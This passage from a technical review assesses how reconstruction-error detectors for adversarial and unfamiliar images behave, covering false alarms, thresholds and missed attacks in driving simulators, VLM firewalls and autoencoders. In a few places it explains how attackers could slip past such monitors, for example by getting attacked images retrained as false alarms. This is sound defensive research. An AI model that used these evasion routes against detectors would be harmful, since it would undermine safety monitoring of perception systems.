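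Video causes a larger problem, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames when the camera records 30 frames a second. If the VAE rebuilds a sign badly in one frame, it will probably do so in the next 20. Cai and Koutsoukos warn in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that a martingale computed over such frames keeps growing even when the input is normal.

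Their VAE detector therefore starts a new martingale for every frame. It draws N latent codes for the image, decodes them, and computes a reconstruction error and a p-value for each. To avoid choosing ε, it averages the product of the N factors over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the N p-values as independent, which is doubtful. The latent codes are drawn independently, but all N reconstructions are compared with the same image, so an image that is hard to reconstruct will give N small p-values together. Ten independent p-values of 0.01 would almost never occur together by chance, but with ten reconstructions of one image, they might occur for nearly 1% of clean images. Ville's inequality then gives no usable threshold. In one of their normal test drives, the p-values fell as the car approached a speed limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, and rose again once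 the car had passed it.

The detector combines frames in a second step, a cumulative sum or CUSUM test. Let M be the martingale for a frame. The running total S starts at 0 and changes with each frame t:

S(t) = max( 0, S(t − 1) + M(t − 1) − δ )

The detector raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a threshold τ. The experiments use log M because M can be very large, and each frame adds log M − δ to S. With δ = 12 and τ = 80, frames with log M = 30 each add 18, so starting from zero, the fifth in a row sets off the alarm. Frames with log M below 12 bring S back towards zero, so a brief disturbance fades without an alarm. The test does not require frames to be independent, but it does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, and the engineer has to find δ and τ by trial.

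### A simulated emergency brake

Cai, Li and Koutsoukos tested this procedure against a digital attack in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, 2020). A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and a controller brakes to stop the car one to three metres short.

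The distance estimate and the detector use the same network, a VAE for regression (predicting a number instead of a class). During training, a penalty pulls each image's latent code towards a bell curve that depends on the estimated distance, whereas an ordinary VAE uses the same standard bell curve for every image. Pictures of near and far cars therefore occupy different regions of the latent space. Cai and colleagues trained the network on 8,160 simulated images, and its average distance error on test images was 0.40 metres.

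The attack changed each image by a step of size 0.02 in the direction that brought the distance estimate closer to 100 metres. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this adds only about 0.0004 to the mean squared error when the reconstruction stays the same and the change is unrelated to the existing residual. But the attack also moves the code into the region for distant cars, so the decoder draws a car farther away than the one in the picture. Cai and colleagues attribute the large reconstruction errors to this mismatch. In the attacked episode they describe in detail, the estimate was wrong by almost 20 metres and the car crashed.

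The test included 100 normal and 100 attacked episodes. Each attack started one to three seconds into the drive. N is the number of codes drawn per image.

| N | δ | τ | False alarms | Missed attacks | Average delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1 frame (0.05 s) |
| 5 | 7 | 23 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4 frames (0.20 s) |
| 10 | 10 | 62 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4 frames (0.20 s) |
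| 10 | 12 | 80 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 6 frames (0.30 s) |
| 20 | 18 | 120 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3 frames (0.15 s) |
| 20 | 20 | 280 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 9 frames (0.45 s) |

At 95 km/h, the longest average delay corresponds to about 12 metres of travel. The settings with N = 20 would be hard to use as they stand, because the network took about 76 milliseconds per image and a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. With N = 10 it took 38 milliseconds, which is fast enough to keep up.

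The results are very good for this one attack, but 100 clean episodes are a short test. The normal episode that Cai and colleagues plot lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the test covered about 12 minutes of clean driving, and a detector that averaged as many as 15 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of getting through it without one. The scenery was also always the same kind of braking run as in the training images. (The p-value formula in the paper leaves out both 1s, so an image with a larger error than every calibration image gets p = 0. The martingale is then infinite unless the program substitutes a small positive number.)

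In the earlier experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos used a separate VAE and varied the rain instead of attacking the images. The training data covered rain settings from 0 to 20 on the simulator's 0-to-100 scale. The detector raised an alarm in all 92 episodes with heavier rain, after 18 to 20 frames on average, and in at most 2 of the other 108. They chose δ and τ by searching for values that kept the average delay under 25 frames, apparently using the same episodes. They count the alarms in heavy rain as correct because the distance estimate became unreliable, with an error of almost 11 metres in one case. All 92 would be false positives for a detector meant to catch attacks.

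### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test of thresholds under changing conditions, with no attacked images. Their tool, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to warn that a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road.

SelfOracle sets its threshold from a fitted curve instead of counting calibration errors. Stocco and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers with two parameters, shape and rate. They reasoned that the sum of many squared, normally distributed pixel errors roughly follows such a curve. In their worked example, fitted to a VAE's errors on normal driving images, the shape is 15 and the rate is 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a planned false-positive rate of 5% and 0.065 for a rate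 of 1%.

A fitted curve can give thresholds for false-positive rates too small to estimate by counting, such as one in 10,000, but only if its far tail is accurate. The theory gives little reason to expect that. A shape parameter of 15 is what 30 independent squared errors of equal variance would produce, but an image has thousands of pixels. The curve is therefore better understood as a description of the errors that Stocco and colleagues observed.

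SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few frames and compares that average with the threshold, to avoid alarms over a single odd frame. Stocco and colleagues tested it in Udacity's driving simulator, with three driving networks on three tracks. Each network drove each track in eight conditions, which were the training conditions, a day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day and night cycle combined with each kind of weather. This made 72 simulations of two laps each. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. An alarm counted as true only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames before the car crashed or left the road, so that there was time to react. An alarm in a normal window counted as false.

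The VAE's results, totalled over the three driving networks, were:

| Planned false-positive rate | Measured, training conditions | Measured, new conditions | Crashes and departures predicted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 405 of 526 (77%) |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 294 of 526 (56%) |

The false-positive rate under new conditions was more than twice the planned rate at the first setting and five times the planned rate at the second. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms in both columns but did not make the rate more predictable. The 5% setting produced 1,027 false alarms and 405 true ones under new conditions, even though crashes and departures were far more frequent in these simulations than they would be on a road.

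The planned 5% false-alarm rate is for single images, while the measured 4.6% is for three-second windows, after averaging and after leaving out repeated alarms that closely followed the first. The close match between the two rates is therefore weaker evidence for the gamma curve than Stocco and colleagues suggest. An hour has 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate would produce about 55 false alarms even in familiar conditions, and a 0.2% rate would produce two or three.

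### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Recent evidence on whether a threshold carries over to other data comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). Its detector, SAEgis, protects a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. SAEgis is not a VAE and does not use reconstruction error as its score. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activations in terms of 32,768 features, of which only 64 may be active at once. SAEgis picks the 256 features that respond most to attacked images compared with clean ones, and raises an alarm when a new image activates too many of them. It therefore needs some attacked images in advance, though not for the threshold, which it sets at the 98th percentile of scores on 100 clean images. (The paper also tried the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score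 and found negligible differences between clean and attacked images.)

The experiments used two collections of everyday images, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one of medical images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images, with a planned number of 2 false alarms. The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are true) and the detection rate, which together give the actual number of false alarms. For example, if 97 attacked images raise an alarm and precision is 88.1%, there are 110 alarms, of which 13 are false. The table shows the number of false alarms for the version of SAEgis that combines three layers of the model, tested against three attack methods.

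| Threshold set on | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medical | Medical | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 2 | 10 | 16 |

With 100 calibration images, a threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate depends on the two or three largest scores, so chance could easily explain 5 false alarms, but not 22. The columns differ because the attack method determines which features SAEgis counts. Thresholds set on NIPS17 worked on medical images, but those set on medical images mostly failed on NIPS17, so a threshold that transfers from one dataset to another is not evidence that the reverse will work.

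A single-layer version did worst when it moved from LLaVA to medical images. Against SSA-CWA, it flagged 41 of the 100 clean images, because clean medical images activated more of the chosen features than the calibration images had. Against M-Attack, the scores of medical images shifted the other way, and the detector flagged only one clean image but missed 34 of the 100 attacks.

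## Why clean but unusual images raise false alarms

### When an alarm counts as a mistake

Engineers use the same reconstruction error to find both attacks and images unlike the training data. An alarm on a rare but genuine image is a false positive if the goal is to find attacks, but correct if the goal is to find unfamiliar images. Seldon presents its VAE detector as a tool for finding unfamiliar images, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes driving monitors that use the error to detect unexpected conditions such as a change in the weather.

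The detector's error rates depend on what it is used to find, even if every alarm stays the same. In the background section's invented test of 1,200 sign pictures, 40 of the 1,000 unattacked pictures raised an alarm. If an engineer is looking for unfamiliar pictures instead of attacks, 25 of those 40 alarms are correct because unusual pictures raised them. The other 25 unusual pictures raised no alarm, so they now count as misses.

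A user may also care about something other than whether an image is attacked or unfamiliar. In a thesis on anomaly detection, van de Werken (2025) counts an alarm as false if the data are statistically unusual but irrelevant to what the user wants to know. A similar rule applies to the driving monitor SelfOracle, whose alarms count as false unless the car is about to crash or leave the road. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues attribute its extra false alarms in new conditions to scenes that differed from the training tracks but were not extreme enough to cause a driving error.

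No threshold on reconstruction error can separate a clean image from an attacked one with the same error. If a snow-covered sign and an attacked sign both have an error of 0.02, every threshold flags both or neither. Telling them apart requires information other than the reconstruction error.

### Rare classes, viewpoints and weather

Training lowers the total error over all training images, so a class with few pictures has little influence. The LISA dataset has 1,821 images of stop signs and 2 of 55 mph signs. Suppose a change to the network lowers the error of every stop sign by 0.0001 and raises the error of both 55 mph signs by 0.05. The stop signs lower the total by about 0.18 and the 55 mph signs raise it by 0.10, so the total falls and training favours the change. The extra error of 0.05 on each 55 mph sign is more than three times the alarm threshold of 0.015 in Seldon's CIFAR-10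 example.

A small bottleneck makes these false alarms more likely. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear autoencoder with too little capacity keeps the features that all classes share and drops those specific to one class. Normal members of that class then have high reconstruction errors.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an example in which no images were attacked. It trains an autoencoder on galaxy pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and measures the reconstruction error on 600 others, where the median is 0.0012. Among the eight pictures with the largest errors, five show two or more galaxies close together and two show a single large galaxy filling the picture. In three of the eight, the tilted edge of the telescope frame adds dark lines to the difference between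 the picture and its reconstruction. An astronomer might well want to look at a close pair of galaxies, but all eight pictures would be false alarms if the error were used to detect tampering.

When the input is unlike anything in the training set, the decoder may produce something that resembles the training images instead. *The model is the message* (2025) used an image of a sunflower to test autoencoders trained on Mastcam pictures from Mars. With heavy noise added, the reconstructions were badly distorted and looked more like the Martian scenes than the flower.

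A change in weather can cause a false alarm on every picture. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) trained a VAE on 8,413 simulated pictures of highways in sunshine, then compared the scores of 787 new sunny pictures with those of the same pictures with fog added. The AUC was 1, so every foggy picture scored higher than every sunny one. An attack detector with a threshold set on the sunny pictures would therefore have a false-positive rate of 100% in fog.

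The protected network may handle unusual clean images well, especially if its training data was more varied than the VAE's. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2021) trained a steering network on ten laps of each simulated track and altered 60% of the images by flipping them, shifting them, or changing shadows and brightness. They trained their VAE on only one lap, with no altered images. A shadow that the steering network has learned to ignore can therefore still raise an alarm.

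### Fine texture and the trouble with pixel distance

Even a familiar scene can have a high reconstruction error if it contains a lot of fine detail. The mean squared error compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so it can be a poor guide to how alike two pictures are.

If an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1), shifting a copy sideways by one pixel lines up every black pixel with a white one. The mean squared error between the two is then 1, the largest possible. A uniform grey image with the value 0.5 differs from the stripes by 0.5 at every pixel, so its error is only 0.25, a quarter of the shifted copy's. For stripes w pixels wide, a one-pixel shift gives an error of 1/w, while the grey image's error stays at 0.25. The shifted copy therefore has the lower error only when the stripes are more than four pixels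 wide.

This also explains why VAEs blur. Suppose the latent code records that there are stripes but not whether they start with black or white. If black is 0 and white is 1, a decoder that picks one of the two patterns at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it outputs grey instead, the error is always 0.25. Training on squared error therefore favours grey, and railings, brickwork and foliage lose their detail in the same way.

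Lost detail can easily add more error than an attack does. In a 32 × 32 image, four striped pixels that turn grey in the copy add 4 × 0.25/1,024, or about 0.00098, to the MSE. An attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 adds about the same amount if the copy stays the same.

Yamaç and colleagues measured the effect of detail by scoring clean pictures and blurred versions of them. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the copy is better. Their VAE reached 27.59 decibels on clean pictures and 37.01 on the most strongly blurred ones. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, those figures correspond to squared errors of about 0.0017 and 0.0002, so the sharp pictures had nearly nine times the error of the blurred ones. A camera with a better lens could thus produce more false alarms. (Fog removes detail too, but it also changes the brightness of large areas, which may be why the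 foggy highways scored high.)

The same experiments covered other kinds of degraded pictures. The AUCs in the table measure how well degraded pictures can be told apart from clean ones. "Push and pull" is a training method from the same paper.

| Degradation | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE | Autoencoder with push and pull |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
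| Rain | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Underwater | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Yamaç and colleagues wanted to find degraded pictures, so for them a high figure is a success. In an attack detector, 0.79 for rain means a large number of false alarms on wet days, and 0.95 would be worse still. Push and pull makes changed copies of each training picture, using blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression. It then trains the network to output something close to the original and far from the changed copy. For a picture s, a changed copy s̃ and the network's output ŝ, the added loss is

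d(ŝ, s) + max( 0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃) )

where d is a distance and α sets how far away the output must stay. The method teaches the network to rebuild degraded pictures badly, which is what an attack detector should avoid if the degradation is harmless.

### Noise, lighting and compression

A VAE's copy of an image leaves out most random noise, so sensor noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 adds about as much to the reconstruction error as the perturbation in the stripe calculation. A camera can produce that much noise in poor light. Plain VAEs have flagged harmless noise as an attack even on MNIST digits.

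Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured false alarms on changed but unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Their detector reconstructs the features in a classifier's earlier layers from those in its last layer, rather than reconstructing pixels with a VAE. It combines the reconstruction error with a test of how stable the classifier's output is under small changes to the image. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on clean images, then set it again on images with each change.

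| Change | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Mild changes in lighting did not increase false alarms here, but pixelation, which replaces small blocks of an image with a single colour, caused them on almost four in five images. The new thresholds brought every false alarm rate back to about 5%, but an operator can use them only if they know which change has occurred and have enough clean images that show it.

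In another test, Yun and colleagues added random noise of up to 32/255 to images and kept only those on which the classifier's answer stayed the same. The threshold set for 5% false positives gave 17.5%, and the one set for 1% gave 12.4%. The stricter threshold therefore removed less than a third of the false alarms, rather than the planned four-fifths.

Other detectors are more sensitive to lighting. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tested industrial inspection systems that compare each product photo with normal ones. Changes in lighting and camera position lowered their AUC by 9.7 to 34.1 percentage points. In some systems, scores shifted between conditions but still separated good products from faulty ones within each condition, so setting a separate threshold for each condition would help. Other systems lost that separation within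 a single condition, which a new threshold cannot restore. In *NFAD* (2026), a change in contrast lowered a similar detector's AUC from 98.8% to 85.1%.

JPEG compression could lower or raise the reconstruction error. It discards fine detail that a VAE would have failed to reconstruct, which should lower the error. But strong compression also leaves visible edges between blocks of pixels, which could raise the error because a VAE trained on higher-quality files hasn't learned to reconstruct them.

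### Gradual change after deployment

The reconstruction errors of clean images rise slowly as lenses get scratched, sensors age, and towns replace their signs. Suppose clean errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half its average, and the threshold is set at the 95th percentile. If the average then rises each month by 5% of its original value and the spread stays the same, the false-positive rate goes from 5% to about 15% after six months and 33% after a year, though no single month's change is large enough to attract attention.

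An operator then has to decide whether a rise in alarms is permanent. Stocco and Tonella recommend updating a monitor quickly after a lasting change but not during a brief one. However, a week of snow may look the same as the start of a snowy winter for several days, and a sustained attack might look the same too.

### Likelihood, reconstruction error and complexity

Replacing the reconstruction error with the likelihood, the probability density p(x) that the whole model assigns to a picture, would not necessarily prevent these false alarms. For a VAE, the likelihood depends on how probable the latent codes are as well as on how well the decoder rebuilds the picture from them, so two pictures with the same reconstruction error can have different likelihoods.

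Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can rank unfamiliar pictures as more normal than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a model that computes the likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers.

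The same reversal appeared with VAEs and with PixelCNN, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time. It also appeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits (2.958 bits for clothing, 1.833 for digits). It did not appear when they swapped the original datasets, training Glow on house numbers and testing it on CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, they traced the gap to the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

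A simpler explanation, proposed by Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, is that simple pictures get high likelihoods wherever they come from. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of twelve datasets. Random noise had the lowest, and clean photographs of traffic signs had the second lowest. To change only the complexity, Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each picture was one colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

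A threshold on likelihood would thus flag intricate but familiar pictures before plain, unfamiliar ones. The blurred photographs in Yamaç and colleagues' experiment, and the digit 1 that An and Cho's VAE rebuilt so easily, suggest that reconstruction error has a similar bias. But the figures for likelihood don't apply to reconstruction error, because the two scores can rank the same pictures differently.

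### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues estimate a picture's complexity from its file size after lossless compression, L(x), also in bits per dimension, and subtract it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a familiar forest scene takes 4.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 under the compressor, while an unfamiliar house number takes 2.4 and 2.1. The score is the model's bits minus the compressor's, so the forest scores −1.0 and the house number +0.3. The house number is now more suspicious than the forest, even though its likelihood is higher. The model was trained on one kind of picture and the compressor was built for all kinds, so the model should save more bits relative to the compressor when the picture is familiar.

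The table gives AUCs for telling other datasets from CIFAR-10, using Glow and a version of PixelCNN.

| Other dataset | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
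| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The correction works very well for house numbers and much less well for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose pictures resemble CIFAR-10's. The last row should be 0.5 because its pictures are familiar. With Glow, the correction moves that value further from 0.5, which is another reason to set thresholds on pictures from outside the training set. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) proposes a similar correction for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

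A VAE detector can't subtract a picture's compressed size in bits from its squared reconstruction error, because the two have different units. An engineer could instead fit a line that predicts the reconstruction error of clean pictures from their compressed size, and flag any picture whose error is well above the line. This should reduce false alarms on foliage and brickwork.

The correction could make faint attacks much harder to detect, because a perturbation also makes a picture harder to compress. If an attack changes each value by plus or minus eight steps in an unpredictable pattern, recording the signs takes one bit per value, and the compressed size of a smooth picture can grow by about that much. Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.002 for each extra bit per value. The attack adds 0.00098 to the error and the correction subtracts 0.002, so the attacked picture ends up with a lower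 corrected error than the clean one. Serrà and colleagues tested the correction on whole foreign datasets, where this problem does not arise.

Another response to the likelihood results is to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that familiar inputs need not lie where the density is highest. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions peaks at the origin, yet nearly every random draw lands about 55 units away, because the region around the peak is so small. Their test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data.

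*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) applies the same idea to the reconstruction errors of cosmological maps and treats both very small and very large errors as signs of unfamiliar data. In an attack detector, flagging very small errors would add false alarms on images of blank walls and empty skies. An engineer who kept the total false-positive rate at 5% and split it evenly between small and large errors would have to raise the upper threshold from the 95th to the 97.5th percentile, and would miss more attacks that increase the error.

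### More varied data

The obvious way to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar images is to collect more of them for training. *The model is the message* recommends training autoencoders on very diverse images before specializing them for a particular task. A VAE trained on snowy images should reconstruct snowy roads better, so the threshold can stay low.

A network trained to rebuild more kinds of images may also rebuild more attacks. Stocco and Tonella left altered images out of their VAE's training so that it would not learn to reproduce the disturbances it was meant to detect. Training an attack detector on images with noise or dirt carries the same risk, since some attacks look like noise or dirt.

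Adding variety to the calibration set leaves the VAE alone and changes only the threshold. Yun and colleagues measured what this does to missed attacks, averaging over 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. They calibrated a score on 5,000 images with one harmless change, or with three changes mixed together, each time aiming for 5% false positives. (Part of the score compares each image with its clean original, which a detector in use would not have.)

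| Calibration images | False positives, cropped | False positives, mirrored | False positives, noisy | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 3.9% |
| Mirrored only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 20.2% |
| All three | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

Calibrating on a mix of the three kinds of image brought all the false-positive rates close to 5%, but the detector missed three times as many attacks as it did when calibrated on cropped images alone. This trade-off may be worthwhile, because attacks are likely to be rare. Anyone who measured only the false alarms would not see the increase in missed attacks.

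### Retraining on false alarms

Once a detector is in use, its false alarms show which pictures the VAE needs to learn. Stocco and Tonella built a system that collects these pictures automatically for the VAE in SelfOracle. If the VAE raises an alarm while the car is driving well, the system stores the frame as a likely false alarm.

The system was tested with two measures of good driving. One is the car's distance from the centre of its path, with a limit of 0.5 or 1.5 metres depending on the track. The other is how closely the steering network's outputs agree when it is run 128 times with random parts switched off. The system then retrains the VAE, weighting each frame by its reconstruction error. A frame with an error of 400 gets four times the weight of one with an error of 100. Because its error is also four times as large, it contributes 16 times as much to the total loss at the start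 of retraining.

Retraining based on the car's position cut the average number of likely false alarms in a sunny drive from 149 to 3 when the VAE had a latent code of 16 numbers and the usual training objective. With only two numbers in the code, 58 remained. In rain, which was absent from the VAE's training data, the retrained 16-number version predicted 91% of the failures three seconds ahead, up from 73% for the original, and 90% of its alarms were correct, up from 70%.

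Retraining can also make the VAE worse at what it already does well, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella measured how much the error changed on frames that were below the threshold before retraining. For the 16-number VAE trained on squared error, the error changed by an average of 12% to 17% of the threshold, depending on the track. An earlier method, which duplicated the false alarms and discarded some of the other frames, caused more forgetting and removed fewer false alarms.

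These results are excellent for a driving monitor, but the failures came from heavy rain, so they are little evidence of how often the monitor would miss attacks. An attacker could also exploit the rule for choosing frames. If an attacked image raises an alarm while the car is still near the centre of its path, the system will store the image as a false alarm and train the VAE to rebuild it. An attack detector would need a person to confirm each false alarm, or evidence that the attacker can't influence.

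### Perceptual distances

Perceptual distances are meant to compare pictures as people do, but some still rate flat grey as a better match for the stripes than their shifted copy. The widely used structural similarity index, for example, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and gives 1 for a perfect match. The stripes and their shifted copy have exactly opposite patterns, so they score about −1, while the stripes and flat grey score close to 0.

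A distance that compares the strengths of the wave patterns in two images and ignores their positions works better. Shifting the stripes doesn't change those strengths, so a striped image is at distance zero from its shifted copy and far from plain grey. But switching to this distance only after training may raise *more* false alarms, because the VAE has already learned to reconstruct fine texture as grey. The engineer would also have to train the VAE with the new distance, so that misplaced stripes no longer increase the loss and the VAE learns to reproduce them.

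An attacker can also exploit any tolerance of this kind. A distance that ignores position, for example, can't detect a perturbation that only moves patterns around. Distances computed from a classifier's features can instead fail when the attacker designs the perturbation on substitute classifiers trained to resist attacks, as the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10 showed.

### Filtering out harmless variation

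Engineers who know what harmless changes look like can try to remove their effect from the score. *NFAD* alters a small set of clean pictures, records how the detector's residuals respond, and filters out the few directions in which the residuals vary most. The contrast change had lowered the AUC to 85.1%, and filtering brought it back to 91.0%, with no loss on unchanged pictures. Filtering also helped with blur and noise, which were not used to build the filter. But in the linear model of an autoencoder, the filter enlarges the subspace in which the detector misses changes, so any part of an attack that lies in the filtered directions also disappears from the score.

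*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* studies a system in which a small device runs the first layers of a classifier and sends the resulting features to a server. An attacker can intercept and replace the features. Bursts of radio interference also corrupt some of them. This noise usually has little effect on the classifier, but in one comparison it raised a VAE detector's false-positive rate from 0.4% to 30.1%, while the detection rate stayed at about 95%.

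The detector uses the fact that a burst damages only a few values. It takes the absolute differences R between the features and their reconstruction, and adds two numbers to the usual reconstruction error and shift in the latent code. One is the median of R, and the other is the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median( |Rᵢ − median(R)| )

If five differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 5, their mean is 1.12, almost all of it from the 5. Their median is 0.2, and their median absolute deviation (MAD) is only 0.1. A burst should therefore produce a large reconstruction error with a small MAD, while an attack that changes most of the features should raise both. Another model, trained only on unattacked but sometimes noisy features, learns which combinations of the four numbers are normal.

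The paper makes its attacks by blending the latent code of the genuine features with another code and decoding the result. The table shows AUCs for the VGG19 classifier, without and with the two added numbers, when the other code makes up 20% or 80% of the blend.

| Noise | Classifier accuracy lost | 20% blend, without | 20% blend, with | 80% blend, without | 80% blend, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
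| Moderate | 0.2 points | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Severe | 0.6 points | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Extreme | 8.3 points | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Several of the figures without the added numbers are below 0.5, so noisy but genuine features usually looked more suspicious than attacked ones. The new detector does much better under moderate noise, but under severe noise it performs close to chance against the 80% blend. These results are for features from layer 20 of the classifier. For three earlier layers, the new detector's AUC under severe noise was at least 0.99. The gain came largely from catching more attacks. Against weak attacks, the older detector had the lower false-alarm rate, but only because it missed most of them.

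The method assumes that harmless noise affects a minority of values and that an attack affects most of them. This is reasonable for radio interference and for this particular attack. But in a detector that worked on pixels, a sticker covering a tenth of the picture would produce a large error in a few places and leave the MAD almost unchanged, just as a burst of harmless noise does.

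## Why some attacked images pass unnoticed, and how this is tied to false alarms

A reconstruction detector misses an attack when the VAE rebuilds the attacked image about as well as clean ones. This can happen because training rewards only a low error on clean images. The penalty on the latent code stops the VAE from copying every image perfectly, but it does not determine which unfamiliar images the VAE will copy badly.

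### Rebuilding images unlike the training data

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, call this problem outlier reconstruction. They trained an ordinary autoencoder on MNIST digits and then gave it other images. It reproduced a completely black image, fragments of digits, and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. It failed to reproduce a picture of a shirt, so it had not just learned to copy its input. Yoon and colleagues note that VAEs also reconstruct outliers.

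For a linear autoencoder, Bouman and Heskes also show how to construct such outliers. They start from the projection of a training image at the outer edge of the data and move outward, as far as they like, within the subspace that the autoencoder copies exactly. (Pixel values do have limits, so a real image file can only go so far.)

Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network acts like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the area the data covered. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this. But when the data formed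 two separate clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder had a strip of low error between them.

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST with a latent code of only two numbers. Because the code was so small, they could decode a grid of points, reconstruct each resulting image and map the error. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that resembled none of the three but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. After training on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while normal digits had errors of at least 1.61. (These are presumably sums over the 784 pixels, since a mean could not exceed 1.) A threshold low enough to catch either image would also have flagged every normal digit.

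In the second experiment, another region of low error contained slanted 1s, which were legitimate but uncommon in the training data. An autoencoder that can reconstruct images beyond its training examples therefore raises fewer false alarms on unusual clean images, but it may miss some anomalies for the same reason.

The failures appeared only with some choices of digits and some random seeds (the seed fixes a network's starting weights and the other random choices in training). Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. An engineer who has only clean images can't tell from the errors on those images whether such regions exist, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before using a detector.

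None of these images was an attack on a classifier. An attacker has a much harder task, because the image must still look like a stop sign to people, fool the classifier and have a low reconstruction error.

### A bottleneck that is too loose or too tight

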